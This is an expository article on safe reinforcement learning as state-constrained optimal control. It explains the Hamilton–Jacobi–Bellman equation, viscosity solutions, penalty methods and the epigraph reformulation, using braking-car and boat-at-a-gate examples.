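# Safe reinforcement learning as state-constrained optimal control: the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman approach

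## Acting well without ever entering a forbidden state

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to do better over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid failures such as a collision, a fall or an overheated motor while it pursues its task. One strict version of this requirement comes from optimal control, the branch of mathematics that studies how to steer a system at the lowest cost. The designer marks some states of the system as forbidden and looks for the lowest-cost behaviour that never enters them. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, a partial differential equation, links the lowest achievable costs at neighbouring states, and a growing body of work tries to train neural networks to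 solve it.

### States, actions and costs

The state, x, is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The action, u, is what the agent chooses, such as how hard to brake. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. When the agent takes action u in state x, the system moves to a new state f(x, u) and the agent incurs a cost ℓ(x, u), which might represent fuel, time or distance from a goal. Machine-learning texts such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) usually describe rewards to maximise, while control theory texts such as Bertsekas's *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describe costs to minimise. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the two conventions describe the same problems.

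Following a policy from a starting state x₀ produces a sequence of states x₁, x₂ and so on, and a total cost

J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γ ℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ² ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …

The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of costs finite. A cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

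A value function assigns to each state the total cost that the agent will pay from there. The optimal value function V gives the lowest total that any policy can achieve, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + γ V(f(x, u)) ]

After its first action, the agent faces the same problem from a new state, so the lowest total cost, V, is the cost of one step plus the discounted V of the next state, minimized over the available actions. Suppose every step costs 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and reaching the goal ends all costs. Then V is 1 one step from the goal, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 two steps away, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 three steps away. An agent that knows V needs no further planning, because it can compute this sum for each action and take the action with the smallest.

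If the designer knows f and ℓ, a computer can find V by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side of the equation. Murphy notes that each sweep multiplies the worst error by at most γ, a property called contraction. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut the error to less than one per cent of its initial value. An agent that does not know f can learn from experience instead. In temporal-difference learning, it observes a single step from x to a next state x′ and moves its estimate of V(x) part of the way towards the target ℓ + γ V(x′). With one table entry per state, this converges, under suitable conditions, to the value of the policy the agent is following. Murphy warns that it may diverge with a neural network in place of the table, because the target depends on the estimate being updated.

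### Two meanings of "safe"

A Markov decision process is the set-up just described, with chance allowed: the next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Most early work on safe reinforcement learning used a variant called the constrained Markov decision process, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Altman's work of 1999. It adds a separate safety cost c(x), say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The agent minimises its expected task cost subject to

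E[ c(x₀) + γ c(x₁) + γ² c(x₂) + … ] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over everything random.

A state constraint is a requirement on every moment. It uses a constraint function g that is positive exactly on the forbidden states, and it reads

g(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

Several requirements fit into one g, since the largest of the individual functions is positive whenever any of them is.

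Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) observe in *Safe Score Matching* that even an optimal solution of the first condition can include individual runs that violate the second. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot incurs a safety cost of 1 if it falls down the stairs, which ends the run, and the limit d is 0.05. A shortcut past the staircase saves time but leads to a fall on one run in a hundred. A policy of taking the shortcut meets the first condition, because its expected safety cost is at most 0.01, but violates the second, because some runs end in a fall.

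Discounting can also allow a failure that happens on every run. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 adds 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the total, so a robot that is certain to fall at that step still satisfies the limit of 0.05.

The usual way to solve the constrained process is to minimise the task cost plus λ times the amount by which the safety cost exceeds d. Training raises the multiplier λ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that setting d to zero turns the cumulative condition into the state constraint, because costs that are never negative can sum to zero only if each of them is zero. This works as a definition but makes training awkward, because the agent can never be under a limit of zero, so λ can rise but never fall. A safety cost that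 is either 0 or 1 also carries no information about near misses. Relatedly, Yang and colleagues consider continuous functions, such as the distance to an obstacle, better suited to locating the boundary of what is safe.

Bounding the average is right for some purposes, such as limiting wear on a gearbox, where the operator cares about the total. But *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where it is clearly wrong: a self-driving car that must not collide, and a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. In both cases, a single violation is a failure that later good behavior cannot make up for.

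The strict condition can be impossible to meet. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can guarantee that a drone stays off the ground. Much of the work on state constraints therefore assumes that the action fully determines the next state, as Li and colleagues do. Rao and colleagues instead let an adversary pick disturbances from a fixed set and require safety against the worst of them.

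### The braking car

Being in an allowed state now is not enough to satisfy a state constraint. For example, suppose a car with position p and speed v is heading for a wall at p = 1 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. The constraint function is g = p − 1, so every position up to and including the wall is allowed, whatever the speed.

Under full braking the speed after time t is v − t, and the car stops at t = v. The distance it covers in that time is the integral of v − t from 0 to v, which is v²/2. It therefore comes to rest at p + v²/2. Any gentler braking leaves the speed higher at each moment and carries the car further. So for v above 0, the car can stay on the right side of the wall if and only if

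p + v²/2 ≤ 1

At v = 1 the stopping distance is 0.5, so from p = 0.5 the car can stop just as it touches the wall. From p = 0.6, even with the brakes fully on from the start, it reaches the wall after 0.55 time units, still moving at a speed of 0.45. Yet g is −0.4 at p = 0.6, well inside the allowed range.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in allowed states forever. For a car moving towards the wall, the kernel is the region under the curve p + v²/2 = 1; for a car at rest or backing away, it is every position up to the wall. Yang and colleagues call this set the maximum endlessly feasible region and prove that it contains exactly the states that some policy can keep safe at all future times. Bertsekas traces a closely related problem, the "reachability of a target tube", to a 1971 doctoral thesis.

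A safety check that covers only one step ahead can miss the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.1 time units, and the check rejects any action that would put the next position beyond the wall. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, the car can still avoid a crash, but only by braking as hard as it can immediately. Coasting for one step takes it to 0.6, which passes the check even though the crash is now unavoidable. If the car then brakes as hard as it can, the next five positions also pass, the fifth being 0.975. The check rejects every action only at that point, half a time unit after the crash became unavoidable.

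Looking further ahead helps if the horizon is long enough. Yang and colleagues simulated a similar car with a maximum deceleration of 10 metres per second squared and decisions every 0.1 seconds. The aim was to brake as little as possible without hitting an obstacle. Their controller replanned at every step and enforced the constraint over only the next n steps. With small n, some cars that started inside the viability kernel crashed because the controller braked too late. With n = 10, or one second, the controller stayed safe from nearly every state in the kernel. But a vehicle with weaker brakes or a higher top speed needs a longer horizon, and a finite check alone can't show how long that horizon must be.

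A safety rule can also be too cautious. In the same study, a stricter rule required the distance to the obstacle to be at least k v². Setting k = 0.05 gives the true stopping distance, which is 5 metres at 10 metres per second, while k = 0.5 requires 50 metres at that speed. The stricter rule kept the car safe, but it excluded many recoverable states and made the car brake immediately where the exact rule let it hold its speed for a while. An agent that must be both safe and efficient therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of the kernel's boundary.

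### The problem in full

Staying in the kernel is still only half the task, since a car that never leaves its parking space is perfectly safe. The full problem asks for the lowest cost among the behaviours that respect the constraint. In continuous time, where f now gives the rate of change of the state, and over a period ending at time T, it reads

ϑ(t, x) = min over u(·) of [ ∫ₜᵀ ℓ(x(s), u(s)) ds + φ(x(T)) ]

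subject to dx/ds = f(x(s), u(s)), x(t) = x, and g(x(s)) ≤ 0 for every s from t to T.

Here u(·) is a whole schedule of actions, and φ is a final cost that depends on where the system ends up. The constrained value function ϑ is infinite where no schedule satisfies the constraint.

*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in essentially this form, with a running cost that depends only on the state. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the end time and the final cost and discounts the running cost over an infinite horizon. The choice of horizon affects which states count as safe. The car at p = 0.6 and v = 1 cannot avoid the wall, but with an end time of T = 0.5 it satisfies the constraint, because under full braking it has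 not yet reached the wall by then. The safe states are exactly the viability kernel only if the horizon is infinite or long enough for the car to stop.

The car also shows that the best plan can run along the edge of safety. Let the running cost be the distance to the wall, 1 − p, with no discounting and no end time, so that the car should reach the wall as soon as it safely can. Starting at rest from p = 0, the best plan is to accelerate fully for one time unit and then brake fully for another. The car switches to braking at p = 0.5 and v = 1, which is on the boundary of the kernel, and follows that boundary to the wall. The remaining cost is 1/6 at the switching point and infinite at any position further on at the same speed.

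Several recent works aim to learn policies for problems of this kind, including those by Tayal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) does this for teams of agents, and *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) does it using only recorded data. All of these works state the constraint as strict, but that does not guarantee that a trained policy obeys it. Li and colleagues, whose method also starts from a strict constraint, say they judge the safety of their trained policies by experiment because the method learns its value functions from data. Zhao and colleagues distinguish policies that are safe once training has finished from methods that also keep the agent safe during training. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator may crash many times before it learns a policy that avoids crashing.

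For a system as small as the car, a computer can tabulate ϑ on a grid. With a hundred points along each axis, two state variables require 10,000 grid points, but six require a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit for related grid methods at about six variables. Robots and aircraft often need more, so researchers are interested in neural networks, which do not require a grid. But a network needs a target to fit, and ordinary networks represent continuous functions, whereas ϑ can jump from 1/6 to infinity across a line that the best trajectory runs along. The remaining questions are which equation such a function satisfies and whether a network can learn it.

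## The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation under a hard constraint

The Bellman equation relates the lowest costs at states one step apart, and it becomes the HJB equation as the step shrinks to zero. A state constraint interferes with this derivation only at the boundary of the allowed set, but this can make the value function discontinuous and, in some problems, give the equation more than one solution.

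### From one short step to an equation

Start with the continuous-time problem without any forbidden states, and let V(t, x) be the lowest cost from state x at time t. Over a short time h the agent holds an action u. It pays about h ℓ(x, u), and the state moves to about x + h f(x, u). The cost still to come is V at the new time and state, so

V(t, x) ≈ min over u of [ h ℓ(x, u) + V(t + h, x + h f(x, u)) ]

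If V is smooth, its value at the new point is about V(t, x) + h ∂V/∂t + h ∇V · f(x, u). Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each state variable, and ∇V · f is the sum of each slope times the speed in that direction. V(t, x) now stands on both sides and cancels. Dividing by h and letting h go to zero leaves the HJB equation:

∂V/∂t + min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + ∇V · f(x, u) ] = 0, with V(T, x) = φ(x)

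Under the best action, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the agent incurs cost. As in discrete time, the best action minimises the bracketed expression.

With an infinite horizon and a discount rate λ, V no longer depends on time, and the equation becomes λV = min over u of [ ℓ + ∇V · f ]. The discount factor for a step of length h is γ = e^(−λh).

### Choosing between solutions at a kink

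The derivation assumed that V is smooth, which fails even in simple problems. Suppose a boat has sideways position y and can move sideways at any speed u between −1 and 1. The only objective is to minimize its distance from 0 at time T. The minimum of u ∂V/∂y over u is −|∂V/∂y|, so the HJB equation is ∂V/∂t = |∂V/∂y|. With time r = T − t remaining, the boat can reduce its distance by up to r, so V = max(|y| − r, 0). V has a kink wherever |y| = r, so its derivatives don't exist there and the HJB equation is undefined.

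A function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at a kink and still be the wrong solution. For example, W = |y| − r has the right final values and satisfies the equation everywhere except at y = 0. But with one unit of time left, it gives a cost of −1 at y = 0, which is impossible because the cost is a distance. Measuring the residual, the amount by which a function fails to satisfy the equation at a point, would not reveal this error if the points were chosen at random, because they would almost never include y = 0.

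Crandall, Evans and Lions developed the standard remedy, the theory of viscosity solutions, in the early 1980s. It tests a candidate function at its kinks by means of smooth functions that touch it there. Suppose a smooth function ψ touches the candidate from below: the two are equal at one point, and ψ is nowhere above the candidate nearby. The candidate is a supersolution if, at every such point,

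∂ψ/∂t + min over u of [ ℓ + ∇ψ · f ] ≤ 0

The candidate is a subsolution if the same expression is at least 0 whenever ψ touches it from above. A viscosity solution is both a subsolution and a supersolution. Where the candidate is smooth, ψ has the same slopes as the candidate at the point where they touch, so the two inequalities together imply the equation.

W fails the supersolution test at y = 0, where the function ψ = −r touches it from below. The time derivative of ψ is 1 and its slope in y is 0, so the expression equals 1. The true value function V passes both tests.

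*An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) also explains the two tests in terms of costs. For a supersolution, some schedule of actions from each state costs no more than the function's value there, so the function is never below the optimal cost. For a subsolution, no schedule costs less than the function's value, so the function is never above the optimal cost. Without state constraints, and under standard smoothness assumptions on the dynamics and costs, the value function is the only function that passes both tests and has the right final values.

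### Soner's condition at the boundary

With the constraint added, the short-step argument still works strictly inside the allowed set, because the agent can take any action for a short while without leaving. On the boundary, some actions lead straight out, and one of them may give a lower objective value than any allowed action. The correct ϑ could fail the subsolution test at such a point, because that test compares the value with every action. The supersolution test needs only one good schedule, and the best allowed schedule suffices.

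Soner's *Optimal control with state-space constraint I* (1986) defines a solution as a function that is a subsolution in the interior of the allowed set and a supersolution on the whole set, including the boundary. He showed that the value function is the only such function, and that it is continuous under an assumption on the dynamics. Mathematicians still use this definition. For example, *State-constrained optimal control of the continuity equation and infinite-dimensional viscosity solutions* (2026) extends it to problems where the state is a distribution of mass.

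The supersolution test on the boundary takes the place of a boundary condition. Suppose there is a river bank at y = 1, so that the boat must keep y ≤ 1, and the final cost is now the distance to a house at y = 3. The boat can get as far as y + r or the bank, whichever comes first, and so

ϑ = 3 − min(y + r, 1)

Without the bank, the value would be 3 − y − r, which satisfies the same equation at every interior point and has the same final values. At the bank with one unit of time left, the true value is 2, but this formula gives 1, which the boat could achieve only by sailing one unit over dry land.

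The incorrect candidate fails the boundary test. At the bank, ψ only has to stay below the candidate on the water side. The function ψ = 2 − r does this and touches the candidate at y = 1. Its time derivative is 1 and its slope in y is 0, so the expression is again 1, but the test allows at most 0. ϑ passes the test because it equals 2 near the bank.

### A gate that makes the value jump

The constraint does more damage in the following example. A boat at sideways position y makes one sideways move u between −1 and 1, then reaches a gate where rocks block every position strictly between −2 and 1. Its cost is its distance from 0 as it passes the gate. The constraint function at the gate is g(y) = min(y + 2, 1 − y), which is positive exactly at the blocked positions.

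The cheapest allowed position is 1, at a cost of 1, and the boat can reach it from any y between 0 and 2. The nearest allowed position on the other side is −2, at a cost of 2, and the boat can reach it from any y between −3 and −1. From a start strictly between −1 and 0 it can reach neither, and everything in between is rock. Therefore

ϑ(y) = 2 for y in [−3, −1]

ϑ(y) = ∞ for y in (−1, 0)

ϑ(y) = 1 for y in [0, 2]

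A shift from −1 to −0.99 changes the outcome from a cost of 2 to certain failure. At each jump, ϑ takes the lower of the neighbouring values, so it is lower semicontinuous. Zidani (2017) notes in *Value Function and Optimal Trajectories for some State Constrained Control Problems* that one cannot generally expect more regularity than this.

Starting further upstream removes the infinite values but leaves a jump in ϑ. With two moves before the gate, the boat can reach position 1 from any y between −1 and 3, and position −2 from any y between −4 and 0, so every start from −4 to 3 now has a safe plan. But ϑ is 1 at y = −1 and 2 just to the left, because a boat starting left of −1 cannot reach position 1 and has to pass the rocks on the other side, at −2.

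### When the agent can turn back at the boundary

The bank and the gate differ in whether an agent at the boundary can still turn back. The inward-pointing condition requires a fixed β > 0 such that, at every state x on the boundary,

min over u of ∇g(x) · f(x, u) < −β

The product ∇g · f is the rate at which g changes, so the condition requires that some action reduce g at a definite rate. At the bank, u = −1 gives a rate of −1 and the condition holds. At the gate, the current carries the boat downstream at a fixed speed. On the upstream face of the rocks, every action takes the boat further in. *Rotational controls and uniqueness of constrained viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi PDE* (2021) traces the condition to Petrov's work on minimum-time problems and to Soner's papers.

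Where it holds, *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* states that ϑ is continuous on the allowed set and is the only solution in Soner's sense. Continuity follows because any trajectory that breaks the constraint by at most δ lies within a distance Cδ of an allowed trajectory from the same start, where C is a constant. So if the start shifts slightly, the old plan breaks the constraint slightly, and a small correction makes it allowed again and changes its value only slightly. No such correction exists at the gate. With two moves, a boat at −1.01 can get to 0.99, only 0.01 short of clear water, but the nearest allowed position within its reach is almost 3 units away.

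The braking car also violates the condition. Its constraint function is g = p − 1, which changes at rate v whatever the driver does, because the brakes act directly only on the speed. If the car reaches the wall with v > 0, no control can keep it from crossing. The same problem arises with any position limit on a machine that the agent controls through forces, as it does with most robots and aircraft. Weaker versions of the condition use higher derivatives of g, but they also fail when the car is already at the wall and moving forward.

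Using the viability kernel as the allowed set does not make the condition hold for the car. This choice replaces g with p + v²/2 − 1, which changes at rate v + vu = v(1 + u). The condition requires this rate to be strictly negative, but full braking, u = −1, only reduces it to 0. The car can therefore follow the edge of the kernel but cannot move back inside it.

Another condition, called the outward-pointing condition, requires that each boundary point can be reached by a trajectory from the interior (Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, 2013, *A general Hamilton-Jacobi framework for nonlinear state-constrained control problems*). Under this condition the value function may jump, but it is still the unique lower semicontinuous solution of an HJB equation. The car also fails this condition, because a car that is at the wall and backing away from it would have had to come from the far side.

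### More than one solution

When neither condition holds, the equation may not determine the value function. Bokanowski, Forcadel and Zidani start from this problem in *Deterministic state-constrained optimal control problems without controllability assumptions* (2011), noting that the HJB equation "may have several solutions".

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the current carries the boat towards a straight slot of zero width, one time unit long, with rocks on both sides. The boat gets through if it reaches y = 0 before the slot and then holds u = 0. Beyond the slot it can finish at zero cost, so ϑ = 0 for every boat that can line up in time. Consider a false candidate that equals 5 for all of those boats and falls steadily from 5 to 0 along the slot. Upstream it is constant, so it satisfies the equation. The supersolution test doesn't reject it because that test rejects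 only values that are too low. The subsolution test is meant to reject values that are too high, but Soner's definition does not apply it on the boundary, and every state in the slot is a boundary state. The false candidate therefore passes, and would still pass if 5 were replaced by 500.

The inward-pointing condition rules this out. Altarovici and colleagues explain that, under this condition, trajectories that stay in the interior can approximate any trajectory that touches the boundary. The subsolution test applies to those interior trajectories, so it also limits the value along the boundary.

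Bokanowski and colleagues treat the case where no such condition is available. They first map costs onto a bounded interval, so that an impossible start has the value 1 instead of infinity. (For instance, the formula 1 − e^(−cost) turns the gate's values of 1, 2 and ∞ into 0.63, 0.86 and 1.) They then prove that the transformed value function is the unique solution of the HJB equation together with some rather elaborate boundary conditions. The result holds even if the dynamics are discontinuous and the allowed set has corners.

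Those boundary conditions are awkward to compute with, so the same paper solves the equation on a slightly enlarged allowed set with ordinary boundary conditions. As the enlargement shrinks, the solutions converge to the true value function at each point, but near a jump the approximation can stay far from the true value until the enlargement is very small. Altarovici and colleagues avoid the jumps by working with a continuous auxiliary function that has one extra variable.

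### Charging a penalty for failure

Reinforcement learning practitioners usually take a simpler approach, in which they let the agent fail, penalize failure heavily, and train the agent with an ordinary algorithm.

A penalty works on the gate with one move. Suppose the cost of hitting the rocks is the boat's distance from 0 plus a penalty P. Excluding P, hitting the rocks reduces the cost most from y = −1, where the boat can go safely to −2 at a cost of 2 or hit the rocks at 0 at a cost of P. So any P above 2 gives the right choice at every start that has a safe one. The penalised value then equals ϑ at those starts and P where failure is unavoidable.

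*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a large enough finite penalty enforces the hard constraint. The dynamics are deterministic, running costs are bounded, and failure ends the run and incurs a one-time penalty p, discounted to the moment of failure. The paper calls the penalised value function safe if every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem is also safe, and optimal for the hard-constrained problem. Its main assumption is that failure comes within some fixed time T_f from every state outside the viability kernel, whatever the agent does. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold p* such that every penalty above p* gives a safe value function.

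When costs are never negative, the argument is short. Let M be the largest value of ϑ on the viability kernel. An agent that leaves the kernel fails within T_f, so the discounted penalty is at least p e^(−λT_f). If this exceeds M, leaving always costs more than the best safe plan, and no optimal policy leaves. It is therefore enough that

p > M e^(λT_f)

Raising the penalty further has no effect inside the kernel, because an optimal agent never incurs it there. The gate example has no discounting, and M is 2 for starts between −3 and 2, so the threshold is again 2.

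The theorem holds only for the strict form of safety. If the designer tolerates a small probability of failure, a penalty can no longer pick out the right policy. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent may either stay put for no reward or take a reward of 1 and then fail. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy takes the reward with probability 0.1. A penalty of 10 makes the two actions equal in value, so taking the reward with any probability is optimal for the penalised problem, even probability 1, which makes failure certain. Under any other penalty, the optimal policy either always takes the reward or never does.

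### How large the penalty must be

The exponential in the threshold can make the required penalty large in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that the agent can delay for 100 steps requires a penalty of nearly three times M, and one that it can delay for 500 steps requires about 150 times M.

Rewards (negative costs) raise the threshold further if the agent can collect them on the way to failure. Massiani and colleagues calculate the threshold for a robot on a shelf. The robot incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it drives off the near end, it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time until it hits the ground. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount rate of 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five. Lowering the discount rate at first reduces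 the threshold, because the distant crash counts for more, but past a certain point it raises the threshold, because it also increases the cost of a long safe journey.

They also computed thresholds on a grid for a simplified satellite, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for being at the target orbit, a penalty of 1 was enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn that reward even when it could no longer avoid violating the constraint. With a cost of 1 for moving fast plus a small cost for thrust, the penalty had to be 136. A designer could easily regard these three cost functions as versions of the same task. The formula for the threshold requires M and T_f, which the designer often does not know before solving the problem.

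T_f may not exist. Suppose a state x changes at rate x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and failure occurs at x = 2. The agent can hold x constant anywhere between −1 and 1. From x = 1 + δ, its best action is u = −1, but the excess over 1 still grows as δeᵗ, so failure comes after ln(1/δ) time units. This time is 4.6 for δ = 0.01 and 13.8 for δ = 10⁻⁶, and it grows without bound as δ shrinks, so no single T_f covers every δ. The theorem then gives no finite threshold, although a finite penalty might still work.

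Massiani and colleagues remark that in continuous time their assumption requires dynamics that are not Lipschitz, meaning that the rate of change can differ sharply between neighbouring states. The braking car seems to be an exception if its speed has an upper limit, because its dynamics are smooth and a car outside the kernel hits the wall within v time units whatever the driver does. Systems with finitely many states, such as the gridded satellite, always satisfy the assumption.

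The exact result can also fail because of the learning algorithm. Several popular methods, such as soft actor-critic, use entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty recovers the constrained solution exactly under entropy regularisation, though a large enough one comes as close as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action matches that of the constrained solution, so a designer can train with randomness and then have the agent always take the most likely action.

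### How steep the value becomes

A fixed penalty keeps the jumps in the value function, whereas a penalty proportional to the constraint violation makes the value continuous. In the gate example with two moves, suppose the penalty is c times the boat's depth in the rocks, as measured by g. From y = −1 − δ, the boat can clip the edge of the rocks at 1 − δ, for a total cost of 1 + (c − 1)δ, or go round safely at a cost of 2. Clipping has the lower cost whenever δ is less than 1/(c − 1). With c = 101, boats within 0.01 of the jump still hit the rocks, and the value climbs from 1 to 2 across that band with a slope of 100. A larger c narrows the band and steepens the slope, but no finite c removes the band.

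Theory for proportional penalties shows the same trade-off. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) study a penalty per unit of time equal to the distance outside the allowed set divided by a small number ε. If the inward-pointing condition and some further assumptions hold, the penalised value converges to ϑ everywhere on the allowed set as ε goes to zero, a classical result they take from Capuzzo-Dolcetta and Lions. They point out that this result concerns only values, and that the agent may still leave the allowed set at any positive ε.

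Their bound on the slope of the penalised value grows like 1/ε. If the running cost has slope at most 1 and the discount rate exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics by 0.5, then ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 202. A small ε also requires a fine grid. The numerical scheme that Kim and colleagues analyse adds artificial smoothing, which can push the simulated state over the boundary even when the policy steers inwards. They show that, with grid spacing h, this effect adds at most a constant times h/ε to the cost, so h has to shrink faster than ε for the error to vanish.

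A large penalty is hard for a neural network to fit because it makes the value function steep. In the gate example with P = 100, one move before the rocks, the value is 100 in a strip one unit wide, 2 on one side of it and 1 on the other. A boat at −0.5 with two moves left can reach either side on its first move, and it should choose the side with value 1. A network whose errors are 2 per cent of its output range is off by about 2, which is more than the difference between the two sides. The network may also smooth out the jump at the edge of the strip, so that doomed states near the edge look acceptable or safe ones look dangerous.

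Penalties still often work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. They recommend the smallest penalty that suffices, because a very large one can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty coefficients can make the training gradients noisier and the behaviour too cautious.

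The theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Its proof relies on the penalty lowering the values of states outside the kernel without changing the values inside. In a network, the same parameters produce both sets of values, so changing those on one side of the boundary also changes those on the other. Massiani and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty still guarantees safe and optimal behaviour in that case.

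## Turning the constraint into an extra variable: the epigraph method

A penalty adds the constraint violation to the cost, so the designer has to choose how heavily to weight the violation. Altarovici and colleagues avoid this choice by introducing a cost limit, z, and taking the larger of two quantities: the amount by which the agent's cost exceeds z and the amount by which it violates the constraint. The resulting function is continuous even where ϑ jumps, and it determines ϑ exactly.

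### The region above the graph

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. For ϑ at time t, it contains every pair (x, z) with ϑ(t, x) ≤ z. These are the pairs for which the agent can finish safely from state x within budget z. For the gate with one move, the epigraph has two separate parts. One covers starting states from −3 to −1 with a budget of at least 2, and the other covers starting states from 0 to 2 with a budget of at least 1. The epigraph has no points above the starting states in between, where ϑ is infinite because no budget is enough.

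The budget acts as an extra state variable that falls at the rate of the running cost:

dz/ds = −ℓ(x(s), u(s)), with z(t) = z

For example, the braking car that starts at rest from p = 0, with a running cost of 1 − p, needs a budget of 1 to reach the wall. It uses 5/6 while accelerating, so it has 1/6 left when it starts to brake and 0 at the wall.

At time T the agent still has to pay the final cost φ, so it overspends by φ(x(T)) − z(T), which equals its total cost minus the initial budget. The auxiliary value function is

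w(t, x, z) = min over u(·) of max{ φ(x(T)) − z(T), max over s in [t, T] of g(x(s)) }

The minimum runs over all schedules of actions, including those that break the constraint, so this problem has no state constraints. Zidani notes that ordinary optimisation has used the same device, called an "improvement function", since Mifflin's work in 1977.

The central theorem is that

ϑ(t, x) ≤ z if and only if w(t, x, z) ≤ 0

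and therefore that ϑ(t, x) is the smallest z with w(t, x, z) ≤ 0.

To prove it, suppose first that ϑ(t, x) ≤ z. Then some allowed schedule has cost at most z. Along it the overspend is at most 0 and g never exceeds 0, so the larger of the two is at most 0. Since w is the minimum over all schedules, w(t, x, z) ≤ 0. Conversely, suppose that w(t, x, z) ≤ 0, and take a schedule that attains the minimum. Both quantities are at most 0 for this schedule, so it satisfies the constraint and has cost at most z. Hence ϑ(t, x) ≤ z. The budgets with w(t, x, z) ≤ 0 are therefore exactly those with z ≥ ϑ(t, x), and there are none if ϑ(t, x) is infinite.

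The choice of g changes the values of w but not the set where w ≤ 0. Any continuous g that is positive exactly on the forbidden states gives the same ϑ, so multiplying g by 10 does not change it, whereas a penalty has to be large enough to enforce the constraint.

### The auxiliary function at the gate

At the gate, the constraint applies only at the final moment. Altarovici and colleagues cover such end-point conditions by putting the final value of the constraint function into the maximum. With one move left, the boat can reach any position y′ within 1 of its start, so

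w(y, z) = min over y′ in [y − 1, y + 1] of max{ |y′| − z, g(y′) }, with g(y′) = min(y′ + 2, 1 − y′)

From y = −0.1, the boat can reach positions from −1.1 to 0.9. The constraint function is lowest at 0.9, where it equals 0.1. Going there has a cost of 0.9, so the overspend is at most 0.1 if the budget z is at least 0.8. Thus w stays at 0.1 for every z ≥ 0.8 and never reaches 0. From y = 0 with z = 1, the boat can go to position 1, where the constraint function and the overspend are both 0, so w = 0.

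With a budget of 2 and y between −1 and 0, w is the smaller of −y and 1 + y. It rises from 0 at one edge to 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the other, while ϑ is infinite throughout. The function w is also continuous at the finite jump in ϑ one move further upstream. With two moves and a budget of 1.5, ϑ jumps from 1 to 2 at y = −1, but a boat at −1 − δ has w = δ for small δ.

Because w is continuous, doomed states near the edge have values close to those of safe ones, and a learning error of 0.1 is enough to label the boat at −0.1 safe. The designer can guard against this by accepting a state only if w ≤ −δ for some margin δ. At the gate, this rejects safe starts between 0 and δ. For starts from δ to 2, it raises the required budget from 1 to 1 + 2δ, and the boat passes the rocks at a distance of δ. Multiplying g by 10 also helps, since w at −0.1 becomes 1 and an error of 0.1 can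 then mislabel only doomed boats within 0.01 of the edge. But w becomes ten times as steep there, which makes it harder for a network to fit.

### The equation for w

The dynamic programming principle for w has a maximum where the usual one has a sum:

w(t, x, z) = min over u(·) of max{ w(t + h, x(t + h), z(t + h)), max over s in [t, t + h] of g(x(s)) }

Either the worst violation comes within the next h units of time, or w at the next state and budget already accounts for it. The running cost does not appear separately because it has already reduced the budget. Letting h go to zero gives

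max{ ∂w/∂t + min over u of [ ∇w · f(x, u) − ℓ(x, u) ∂w/∂z ], g(x) − w } = 0

with the terminal condition

w(T, x, z) = max{ φ(x) − z, g(x) }

Here ∇w contains only the slopes in the original state variables. This type of equation is called a variational inequality. At every point, both expressions inside the outer maximum are at most 0, and at least one equals 0.

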